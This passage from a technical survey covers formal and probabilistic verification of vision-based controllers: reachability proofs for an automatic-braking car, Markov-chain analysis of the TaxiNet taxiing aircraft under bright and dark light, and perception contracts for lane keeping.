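Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random starts in each cell. In the version with a convolutional network and grayscale images, they found collisions in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the other cells safe by unrolling one, two or three control steps. They proved none safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 cells inconclusive.

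The one-step method fails even for the cell where the car is 59.4 to 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the controller does not brake yet, the fastest car moves 1.5 cm in the first step and slows to 0.17 m/s. The method then expands the set to whole cells, so the second step starts with cars up to 0.6 m closer and again traveling at up to 0.3 m/s. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the set has reached the cell next to the obstacle, although the modeled car would have stopped after three steps and 2.6 cm.

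To move down one row of the grid, the car must lose 0.3 m/s before the method next expands the set. To do this in one step, the controller must issue a braking command of at least 0.64 for every possible image. Over two steps, a command of 0.09 is enough, and over three steps the car loses 0.38 m/s without braking.

A lower control frequency helps here, as it did for the taxiing aircraft, because the car slows down more between images. The table gives results for every controller Cai and colleagues tested. Their appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, so the table follows the main text.

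| Controller | Collisions in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

At 5 Hz the car brakes slightly worse than at 20 Hz, with collisions in 154 more cells, but the method proves more than twice as many cells safe. An engineer who chose the control rate with the most cells proved safe would pick the worse controller. The proofs at 5 and 10 Hz also do not apply to the controller that runs at 20 Hz.

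The transformer version reads color images, which have 24 times as many values as the taxiing images. Its generator and controller together contain 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. At 10 Hz, the transformer version gives almost the same results as the convolutional version, but its three-step analysis took 3,609 hours, or about 150 days on a single machine, compared with 374 hours. Like the taxiing times, these totals are only a rough guide. Cai and colleagues also give the 374 hours for the 10 Hz controller, whereas later papers cite it for 20 Hz.

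### Cells where the camera does not matter

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, returned to the 3,868 inconclusive cells and proved 1,116 of them safe in 120 GPU-hours. An argument about stopping distance was enough for 1,105 of these. The braking command is never negative, so the car slows by at least 2.53 m/s every second. If it has enough room to stop at that rate, it is safe whatever the camera records. The researchers proved only 11 more cells safe by bounding the networks.

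With the rounded constants above, applying the stopping-distance test to the whole grid gives 3,776 safe cells. None of these can produce a collision in simulation, so Cai and colleagues must have proved them safe or left them inconclusive. Subtracting the 1,105 inconclusive cells leaves 2,671, almost exactly the 2,669 they proved. Their proofs at 20 Hz therefore appear to cover only cells where the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked.

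At the other extreme, about 3,300 cells contain starting states from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision, and these make up most of the cells with collisions. The controller's behavior therefore decides the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. The three-step method proved none of these safe at 20 Hz. Its 5,739 proofs at 10 Hz must include nearly 2,000 of them, so the 10 Hz results are considerably more informative about the networks.

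### A world model with the sun as an input

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a system's sensors will record. Akinwande and colleagues trained one for the color version of the benchmark. It generates an image from the state and a single latent variable, the height of the sun above the horizon. Its training frames came from 150 drives in the driving simulator CARLA, each with a fixed sun height between 0° and 90°. The simulator records the sun height with every frame, so the network can learn to reproduce the frame directly, without a discriminator.

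The state determines a coarse 4 by 4 layout, and three layers enlarge it to 32 by 32 pixels. The latent variable $z$ then rescales and shifts each feature map $h$, an intermediate picture inside the network:

$$h' = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. This suits changes in light, while the position of the vehicle ahead stays tied to the state. The verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers, and it does so with linear functions. For example, if the factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the feature between 1 and 3, these functions place the product between 1.8 and 2.2 at the midpoint, where its true value is 2.

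Because the latent variable has a physical meaning, an operator can tell which sun heights a proof covers. The proof holds even if the sun moves from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second, but it does not cover rain, fog or a different vehicle ahead.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their world models with the earlier generators on simulator frames that the world models had not been trained on. The pixel errors in the table are root-mean-square values on a scale from 0 to 1.

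| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small adversarially trained copy | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | Cai and colleagues' generator | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
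| Braking, color | Cai and colleagues' generator | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing result is more convincing than the braking result, because the older taxiing generator reproduced the test frames less accurately even though it learned from a network that had been trained on them. For braking, the test frames came from another 50 drives, recorded in the same way as the world model's training drives. The training frames for the older braking generators are unpublished and may have looked different. The color world model also received the correct sun height for each frame, while the older generators ran with their latent variables set to the middle of the range.

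### Resolving the remaining cells

Akinwande and colleagues start with falsification. They simulate thousands of starts and latent values per cell and recheck each collision with more precise arithmetic. They then try several kinds of proof on the cells where they found no collision.

Forward analysis computes the ranges of possible distances and speeds after each step. It proves a cell safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. Unlike the older method, it carries these ranges forward without expanding them to whole grid cells. For the almost stationary car, it would continue from 0.17 m/s instead of going back to 0.3 m/s. If the ranges are still too wide to prove safety, the procedure tightens the linear bounds and divides the cell into up to 36 smaller ones, or 144 in three difficult cases.

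Cai and colleagues used symbolic analysis, which unrolls several steps and bounds them together. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which states could lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward ranges at some step contain none of those states, the cell is safe.

The time limit is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without braking.

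| | Grayscale, Cai and colleagues' generator | Color, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after tightening and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure resolved every cell of the grayscale version. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells, the sum of the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved and the 1,105 that *Closing the Loop* settled by stopping distance. The camera evidently makes no difference in these cells. The advance is in the other 2,762 proved cells, where the car's safety depends on the controller. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the older method had left inconclusive.

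Unrolling decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues say they have not determined why it helps so little. One likely reason is that forward analysis no longer expands its ranges to whole cells, so unrolling has less excess to remove.

The grayscale proofs use Cai and colleagues' generator with its very narrow latent range. Only the color result uses the world model, and there the procedure resolved 82% of the cells. Because the equations of motion are the same, roughly 3,770 of the 4,677 proved cells again need no braking, so about 900 proofs depend on the camera. Another 1,825 cells remained open, including 1,822 that the procedure had not yet analyzed. The first 80% of the grayscale cells took 160 GPU-hours and the remaining 20% took about 880. Akinwande and colleagues expect the color version to need about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if it follows the same pattern.

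The bounds are computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the paper does not claim that the results hold against rounding errors in the software that computes them.

### The cost of attention

The color result also depends on a change to the controller. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the perception network's self-attention layers with convolutional ones, because verifiers still cannot bound attention efficiently. Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, whereas a convolutional layer multiplies the image by fixed weights. With Cai and colleagues' original color generator in the loop, the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-center GPU.

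The experiment measured the difference by giving three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each. All three received images from the same world model and started on the same block of 100 cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

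The convolutional network finished the block and moved on to other cells, taking about five minutes per proved cell. The large attention network took almost an hour per cell and had reached only the easiest ones, because the procedure starts with the cars that have the most room. But the attention network estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the others, so a developer who chooses the convolutional network to obtain a proof gives up some of that accuracy.

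### One image for each state

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables. They posted the work in December 2025 and later retitled it *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their generator produces one image for each state, so uncertainty about the image comes only from uncertainty about the state.

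They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning force the verifier to consider images that the camera would never produce. Their training also compares the controller's response to the real image $I$ and the generated image $\hat I$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{pixel error} + \lambda\,\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\|^2.$$

The second term penalizes an image that looks right but has an object just far enough out of place to change the controller's command. It also ties the world model to one controller, whereas Akinwande and colleagues train theirs without the controller.

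Geng and colleagues tested the method on the simulated tasks MountainCar, Pendulum and CartPole, and on a braking car. The images were grayscale, 96 by 96 pixels. Their generator's squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than that of a generator with latent variables, and the computed sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. The sets were smaller partly because there were fewer images to consider.

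Large starting sets still make the bounds too loose, so the verifier has to split them. The simplest rule halves the range of every state variable, which produces 16 parts per split when there are four variables. Action-guided splitting uses simulations to choose the variable that makes the controller's actions diverge most, including actions at later steps. Considering later actions matters for the braking car because its state also includes the strength of the brakes and the deceleration without braking, which aren't visible in the current image but affect the distance in later ones. The method makes 53% of its splits on these two variables.

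The table compares the share of the starting set that remained undecided after a fixed time.

| Task | State variables | Time limit | Uniform splitting | Best of the other rules | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 400 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 22.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 800 s | 27.5% | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 87.2% | 61.0% | 55.6% |

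Action-guided splitting helps most with four variables, but more than half of the braking set remains undecided. The set is also small, covering distances from 6 to 8 m and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, or about four and a half cells of Cai and colleagues' grid. The requirement is stricter than theirs, however, because the car must also stop within 3.5 m of the obstacle.

Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the excess in the computed sets came from the generator and controller. The share was 36% to 62%, depending on the task, for starting boxes with sides 1% as long as those of the full set, and 83% to 96% for boxes with sides 10% as long. Better bounds on the equations of motion would therefore remove little of the excess for the larger boxes.

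Akinwande and colleagues object that using a single image per state leaves out the environmental variation that makes camera-based verification hard. If a pixel is dark in some frames and bright in others at the same state, training on squared error produces a gray in between, which the camera may never record. The proof then covers the controller's response to the gray pixel but not to the dark or bright one. The objection has little force for MountainCar, Pendulum and CartPole, where software draws a plain picture from the state, but it is much stronger for a road or a runway, where light and surface markings change the image at a fixed state. Nearly the same objection applies to Cai and colleagues' braking proofs, because their latent range is so narrow.

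In an early version of their work, Geng and colleagues tried to account for the missing variation statistically. They measured how far the states in real and modeled runs drifted apart, took a bound that holds for 95% of runs, and enlarged the final reachable set by that amount. The share of successful cells that they could certify fell from 96% to 94% for MountainCar and from 85% to 13% for CartPole, where small errors grow quickly. They omit this step in the latest version, so its proofs apply only to the modeled system, and they leave the transfer to the real system for future work.

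### Sizes handled so far

On a fixed grid, adding state variables is a bigger obstacle than adding pixels. If a third variable were divided into 100 parts, the braking analysis would take one GPU about twelve years, at the grayscale average of about six minutes per cell. Splitting cells only where it helps reduces the computing time, but the time rises quickly again with more variables, as it did for the four-variable braking car.

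The table lists the largest closed-loop analyses with trained image generators. Cai and colleagues continue each calculation until the set of cells stops changing, so their results have no time limit.

| System | Image | Generator parameters | State variables | Control steps covered | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, two steps unrolled (Cai and colleagues) | 8 × 16, gray | 232,000 | 2 | No limit | 3,955 h | Converges near the centerline |
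| Braking, convolutional, 20 Hz (Cai and colleagues) | 32 × 32, gray | 430,000 | 2 | No limit | 374 h | 39% inconclusive |
| Braking, transformer, 10 Hz (Cai and colleagues) | 32 × 32, color | 3.86 million | 2 | No limit | 3,609 h | 8% inconclusive |
| Braking, convolutional, 20 Hz (Akinwande and colleagues) | 32 × 32, gray | 430,000 | 2 | 238 | 1,043 h | All cells resolved |
| Braking, convolutional, 20 Hz (Akinwande and colleagues) | 32 × 32, color | 29,000 | 2 | 238 | 550 h | 18% unresolved |
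| Braking with uncertain brakes, 10 Hz (Geng and colleagues) | 96 × 96, gray | About 31,000 | 4 | 20 | 800 s | 56% undecided |

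## Probabilistic model checking of taxiing and braking

The networks in the previous sections had to be small because a verifier must bound every layer. Boeing's full TaxiNet takes far larger images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues treat it as a black box. They run the network on labeled test images, count how often each true state produces each estimate, and use these counts in place of both the camera and the network. The method gives a probability of failure, not a proof that failure cannot happen, but it needs no model of the camera, and the model it checks does not grow with the network.

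### From test images to a table of errors

The method works with a small number of states, so it divides the taxiway's 16 m width into five bands of 3.2 m each (far left, left, center, right and far right) and the range of headings into three sectors of about 23° each (pointing left, straight ahead and pointing right). The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The run ends in failure if the aircraft goes more than 8 m from the centerline or points more than 35° away from it.

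A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier returns each possible answer for each true class. The table gives the confusion matrix for heading, based on 11,108 images.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count in the first row by the row's total gives the model's probabilities for an aircraft that points straight ahead. It is read as pointing straight with probability 0.675 (4,748 / 7,035), left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. The probabilities for position come from a second table in the same way. An aircraft in the center band is read as being there with probability 0.842, to the right with probability 0.148 and to the left with probability 0.010.

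The network rarely mistakes one side of the centerline for the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues remark that it does not do so, but their counts contain eight cases. It misjudges heading more often, reading 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left. These heading errors cause most of the failures in which the aircraft turns too far.

### One step of the Markov chain

A Markov chain is a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. For the taxiing aircraft, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

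$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat s} \alpha(s, \hat s)\,\big[\,f(s, g(\hat s)) = s'\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha(s, \hat s)$ is the probability that the network outputs the estimate $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, $g$ is the controller, and $f$ gives the aircraft's next state. The bracket equals 1 if the estimate $\hat s$ leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the estimates that lead to $s'$.

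Suppose the aircraft is in the center band and points straight ahead. If the network reads the position and heading correctly, the aircraft continues straight. If it reads the position correctly but the heading as left, the controller turns right to correct an error that does not exist. The probability of this combination is 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. A few other combinations that lead to a right turn bring the total to 0.266. The aircraft turns left with probability 0.121 and goes straight with probability 0.614. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that errors in position and heading are independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge.

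After the unnecessary right turn, the model places the aircraft in the right band, pointing right. The next reading has three possible outcomes:

- With probability 0.764 the controller turns left, and the aircraft points straight ahead again, still in the right band.
- With probability 0.199 it goes straight, and the aircraft drifts into the far right band.
- With probability 0.037 it turns right a second time, and the heading exceeds 35°.

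The third outcome occurs almost entirely because the network identifies a right-pointing aircraft as left-pointing. A failure can therefore occur in two moves, with a probability of 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, adds up all such paths without simulating them one by one. If $q_k(s)$ is the probability of a given failure within $k$ moves from state $s$, then

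$$q_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, q_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $q$ is 1 in the failed state of interest. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for the longest run that Păsăreanu and colleagues timed.

### The probability of failure

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results without listing the values, but the probabilities can be recalculated from their published code and tables. Their run-time check, described below, rejects some images before the controller uses them. The table gives the recalculated values for an aircraft that starts in the center band and points straight ahead.

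| Moves | Leaves the taxiway, no check | Leaves the taxiway, with check | Turns too far, no check | Turns too far, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

With perfect readings, the modeled aircraft would stay in the center band forever, so all these failures come from the reading errors in the tables. Without the check, nearly half of the runs end in one of the two failures within 29 moves.

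These percentages are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating an accident rate, and they are not a forecast for a real aircraft. If the network reads a true heading of 11° as 12°, the model counts a full error because the two values fall in different sectors. A single turn then moves the modeled aircraft into the next sector and 3.2 m sideways. The model also assigns no duration to a move, so 29 moves cannot be converted to seconds.

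The tables come from a limited number of images, which adds statistical uncertainty. For example, 211 mistakes in 1,972 images give a rate of 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.3% to 12.1% by the usual approximation. The uncertainty in this entry alone would put the risk of turning too far within three moves between about 1.5% and 1.9%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to combine the uncertainty of all the entries into a confidence interval for the final probability. They plot intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the intervals are narrower for the system with the check. FACT could not compute intervals for runs of more than three moves within two hours, so the results for longer runs have none.

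The intervals also leave out mistakes that never occurred in the test images. The network classified none of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero, although a true rate of 0.1% could easily produce no cases in a sample of that size. Including such mistakes in a run of two moves raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds and hardly changed the interval.

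Because the model is quick to evaluate, it can also help design a controller. DeepDECS, an earlier method that Păsăreanu and colleagues build on, uses the same kind of table to synthesize controllers with safety guarantees, though without confidence intervals. In the heading table, the network classified the aircraft as pointing left in 4,360 test images, but was right in only 2,010 of them. The controller in the case study acts on every such reading as if it were correct. Synthesis could help here because it can compare other responses, such as waiting for a second reading.

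### The run-time check

The check looks for patterns inside the network that accompany large errors. A tool called Prophecy trained decision trees on 5,554 separate images to find combinations of neuron values for which the network was off by more than 1 m or 5°. One rule matched 755 images, and the network's error exceeded one of these limits on all of them. Evaluating the rules takes little extra time because the network computes the neuron values anyway.

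Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. On these, the average error falls from 1.185 to 1.07 m in position and from 7.86° to 6.39° in heading. The share of correct heading readings rises from 70% to 76%. More important for safety, the share of right-pointing aircraft that the network reads as pointing left falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. This drop accounts for most of the reduction in the risk of turning too far.

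When an image fails the check, the system takes another. After ten failures in a row, it switches to a safe mode, such as handing control to the pilot. In the model, each new image has the same 17.9% chance of failing, so the probability of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. According to the model, the check makes taxiing safer and almost never interrupts it.

### Whether errors are independent

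The chain draws a new reading from the table at every step, independently of earlier readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes test images drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but consecutive images on a taxiway show much of the same pavement in the same light and weather.

If a network misreads one image in ten and its errors are independent, the probability of five wrong readings in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. A network that is always right in good light and always wrong in bad light has the same error rate and confusion matrix if one run in ten takes place in bad light. But it gives five wrong readings in a row in one run in ten, which is 10,000 times as often.

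The real TaxiNet lies between these extremes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides Boeing's images into a bright and a dark set. The network reads the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Given the overall accuracy of 70%, these figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright. The table compares the probability of five wrong heading readings in a row.

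| Assumption about the light | Wrong readings | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn anew for each image | 30.0% | 0.24% |
| Always bright | 8.75% | 0.0005% |
| Always dark | 46.13% | 2.1% |
| Constant within a run, 43% of runs bright | 30.0% on average | 1.2% |

Keeping the light constant within a run makes the sequence five times as likely as when it is calculated from the single table. In the last three rows, errors among images taken in the same light are still assumed to be independent. A shadow or a wet patch that stays in view for several images would make long sequences of errors even more likely.

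The same problem affects the repeated camera readings more severely. A second image taken a moment later shows almost the same scene. The network is deterministic, so an identical image produces identical neuron values and fails the check again. If the light alone determined the outcome, 17.9% of runs would fail all ten readings and switch to the safe mode, compared with 3 in 100 million in the model.

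The true value is probably far from both numbers, but it can't be estimated from the published data, which do not show how often an image fails when the one before it failed. The assumption exaggerates the benefit of the check in another way. In the model, an aircraft in bad light soon receives an image that passes, and images that pass have lower error rates. A real aircraft might not get such an image until the light improves, and it would keep moving while it waited.

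### Bright and dark conditions analyzed separately

Watson and colleagues address the problem by building one Markov chain for bright conditions and another for dark ones. They also record position and heading in a single table, so they no longer have to assume that errors in the two are independent.

The tables show that darkness changes both the number and the kind of errors the network makes. For an aircraft on the centerline and pointing straight ahead, the bright table lists 964 correct readings and 44 that put the nose to the left. The dark table lists 499 correct readings and 621 that put the nose to the left, so the most common reading in the dark is wrong.

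A scenario is a lighting condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. Watson and colleagues summarize each scenario by two sets of numbers. The vector $b$ gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state. The matrix $A$ gives the probability of being in each state at the end without having failed. Two consecutive scenarios combine into

$$A = A_1 A_2, \qquad b = b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

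The second equation adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving it and failing in the second. In the paper's two-state example, a run fails during one scenario with probability 0.2 if it starts in state 1 and 0.1 if it starts in state 2. A run that starts in state 1 has a 0.6 probability of surviving and ending in state 1, and a 0.2 probability of surviving and ending in state 2. If the scenario occurs twice, a run from state 1 fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

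Computing the summaries for the taxiing aircraft took 80 seconds. After that, any sequence of bright and dark periods required only these multiplications. The table gives the results for two scenarios in a row, or 40 steps. Each column shows where the aircraft starts in at least 90% of runs. The other 10% can start in the worst possible state, so the numbers are upper limits for each kind of start.

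| Light | Starts centered and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the centerline | Starts in the far right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Drawn anew at each step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The order of the lighting conditions matters, probably because a bright first period gives an off-center aircraft time to return to the center before the readings get worse.

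The last row uses the single-table approach, which draws the light at random for every image. Comparing it with runs in constant light tests the independence assumption over a whole run. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, at most 0.43 × 3.0 + 0.57 × 55.1 = 33% of those that start centered would fail. This is close to the 30.7% in the last row, even though constant light makes five wrong readings in a row five times as likely. Constant light also concentrates the errors in the dark runs, many of which would have failed anyway, and over 40 steps this nearly cancels the effect of the more frequent long sequences of errors.

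The single table therefore gives a reasonable average here, but it is of little use for deciding when to operate the system. The risk is about 3% in bright light and about 55% in the dark, but the table gives 31% for both.

### Bounds for an unknown sequence of conditions

An operator may not know in advance when the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the distribution of starting states that every scenario preserves. If each scenario starts from a distribution that meets the condition, fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and leaves the surviving runs in a distribution that meets the condition again, then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

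$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k.$$

In the example with two states, the condition allows at most 70% of the runs in either state. The worst allowed start is then 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 2. From this start, one scenario fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, but the paper gives 0.15. After the scenario, neither state holds more than 70% of the surviving runs, so the rule applies. It limits the probability of failure over two scenarios to $1 - 0.83^2$ = 31.1%. This is slightly above the exact worst case of 30.1% because the bound assumes the worst start both times.

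For the taxiing aircraft in bright light, an $\epsilon$ of 1% is enough, so a run of ten scenarios, or 200 steps, fails at most 9.6% of the time. For any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues use an $\epsilon$ of 30.6%. The bound then rises to 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, which is not very informative. They advise treating the high probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse.

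The rule is more useful for a system with at least one very safe condition. Watson and colleagues also modeled a small race car that uses LiDAR, with left turns, right turns and straights as the scenarios. In the model, the car never fails on a sequence of straights alone, however long. If at least 90% of runs start with the car in the middle of the track and pointing straight ahead, it fails in up to 6.9% of runs with four right turns in a row and up to 33.8% of runs with four left turns in a row, so it would do better on a clockwise track.

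Separate tables help only with conditions that someone has thought to separate. Each table needs its own labeled images for every state, and the images within it still have to be independent. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as the light at dusk, to future work.

### Interval models for automatic braking

A confusion matrix assigns a single number to each kind of mistake, even when that number is estimated from few images. An interval Markov decision process replaces the number with a range. The model checker can use any value in the range at each step, and it computes the highest and lowest probabilities of failure that these values allow.

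Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in 20 of 200 images taken at a certain distance. The miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. If the model has ten such distance bins, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals is wrong can be much higher than 5%. Giving each interval a 0.5% chance of being wrong keeps that overall chance at or below 5%, but widens this interval to about 4% to 16%. At a 16% miss rate, the probability of five misses in a row is $0.16^5$, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 100,000 at 10%.

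*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies this approach to automatic braking in the CARLA simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 as the perception network. A model is conservative if its range of outcomes includes the actual system's behavior, so its worst case is at least as bad as the system's. The method produces a model that is conservative with confidence $1 - \alpha$. The user chooses the permitted error $\alpha$, and the method divides it among the bins, as in the example.

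A conservative model alone does not show that a car is safe. If a car actually crashes in 10% of runs, the model's highest crash probability must be at least 10%, and wide intervals can make it much higher.

Intervals account for the uncertainty from a small number of images, but not for errors that occur together. In the example with 200 images, even the highest miss rate in the interval gives five misses in a row only once in 9,500 attempts if misses are independent. If fog caused all the misses, five in a row could occur in every foggy run.

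The intervals also do not show whether the detector will perform as well in a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a check for this. The method first builds an interval model from runs in one environment and computes a lower limit on the probability of safe operation. It then uses runs in the new environment to work out which error rates are plausible there, and calculates the probability that these rates fall within the model's intervals.

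If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, 10 misses in 100 new images would give a probability of more than 90% that the miss rate is still within the 4% to 16% range from above. With 30 misses, that probability would be far below 1%, and the old safety figure would no longer apply. The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities, one that the system operates safely if the model is valid and one that the model is valid in the new environment. The experiments used an artificial waypoint-following task and MountainCar, in which a simulated car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The check reliably distinguished familiar from changed conditions in both, but nobody has yet reported applying it to the taxiing or braking models.

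## Lane keeping on full-size and model vehicles

Keeping a car in its lane is nearly the same task as keeping an aircraft on a centerline, but the published lane-keeping studies include perception networks far larger than TinyTaxiNet. LaneNet, which finds lane markings, reads color images of 512 by 256 pixels, with about 3,000 times as many values as TinyTaxiNet's input. The verifiers described so far cannot bound every layer of such a network over many control steps. Researchers have instead calculated which estimation errors the vehicle can tolerate, then tested how often the network stays within that tolerance.

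### From lane pixels to a steering angle

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, analyzed a small electric car, the Polaris GEM e2, in the robot simulator Gazebo. The car has a front camera. LaneNet marks the pixels that belong to lane lines and separates one line from another. Ordinary software then fits a curve to each line, converts the curves to a view from above, and calculates the car's cross-track error $p$ and heading error $\theta$. A standard steering law, the Stanley controller, turns the two estimates into an angle for the front wheels. With the sign convention of the taxiing aircraft, it is

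$$\phi = -\hat\theta - \arctan\!\left(\frac{0.45\,\hat p}{2.8}\right),$$

limited to 35° in either direction. The first term alone would point the wheels along the lane. The second points them toward its center, more steeply the farther away the car is. The number 2.8 is the speed in m/s, or about 10 km/h.

The controller acts ten times a second, and the car moves according to

$$p' = p + 0.28\sin(\theta+\phi), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.16\sin\phi.$$

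The car covers 0.28 m per step, and dividing this by the 1.75 m between its axles gives 0.16. The calculation uses the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tires never slip.

The road is straight and the lane is 4 m wide, so the safety condition is $|p| \le 2$ m. Since $p$ refers to the middle of the front axle, half the car is already outside the lane when the condition fails. The car starts within 1.2 m of the center and 15° of the lane's direction. To prove that it stays in the lane, Hsieh and colleagues require that the tracking error

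$$V = \sqrt{p^2 + \theta^2},$$

with $p$ in meters and $\theta$ in radians, never increases from one step to the next. The worst start has $V = 1.23$, so a car that always meets this requirement never gets more than 1.23 m from the center.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract, the bound on the network's error that a safety proof assumes, can vary with the vehicle's state. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define a contract as a set of pairs, each with a true state and an estimate. For every pair, if the controller acts on the estimate while the vehicle is in the true state, the next state must still satisfy the invariant, the condition that the safety proof maintains at every step.

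A safety argument then has two parts. The first is that the vehicle is safe if the network obeys the contract. Standard tools can prove this because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. The second is that the network obeys the contract. Astorga and colleagues say that researchers can only test this part, because nobody can specify which images belong to which state.

Hsieh and colleagues' contract for LaneNet is a safe approximate abstraction. An exact abstraction would be a set containing every estimate the network could return at a given state. Theirs is approximate because they first make the set safe and then measure how many of the network's estimates it contains.

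### One region in numbers

Hsieh and colleagues divide the starting states into regions. The middle of their three grids has 80 regions, each 0.3 m wide and covering 3° of heading. Their worked example is the region where the car is 0.9 to 1.2 m from the center and points 12° to 15° away from it.

At 0.9 m and 12°, correct estimates give a steering angle of 12° + 8.2° = 20.2° back toward the center. According to the equations of motion, 10.7° would be enough to keep $V$ from increasing. The estimates can therefore cost the car up to 9.5° of steering. The same calculation for all four corners of the region gives:

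| True state | Steering with correct estimates | Least steering needed | Tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m, 12° | 20.2° | 10.7° | 9.5° |
| 0.9 m, 15° | 23.2° | 13.0° | 10.2° |
| 1.2 m, 12° | 22.9° | 11.0° | 11.9° |
| 1.2 m, 15° | 25.9° | 13.5° | 12.5° |

The first corner has the least room for error, so it sets the limit for the whole region. If errors are measured the same way as $V$, the nearest harmful estimate is 0.164 from the true values, and any estimate closer than that is safe wherever the car is in the region.

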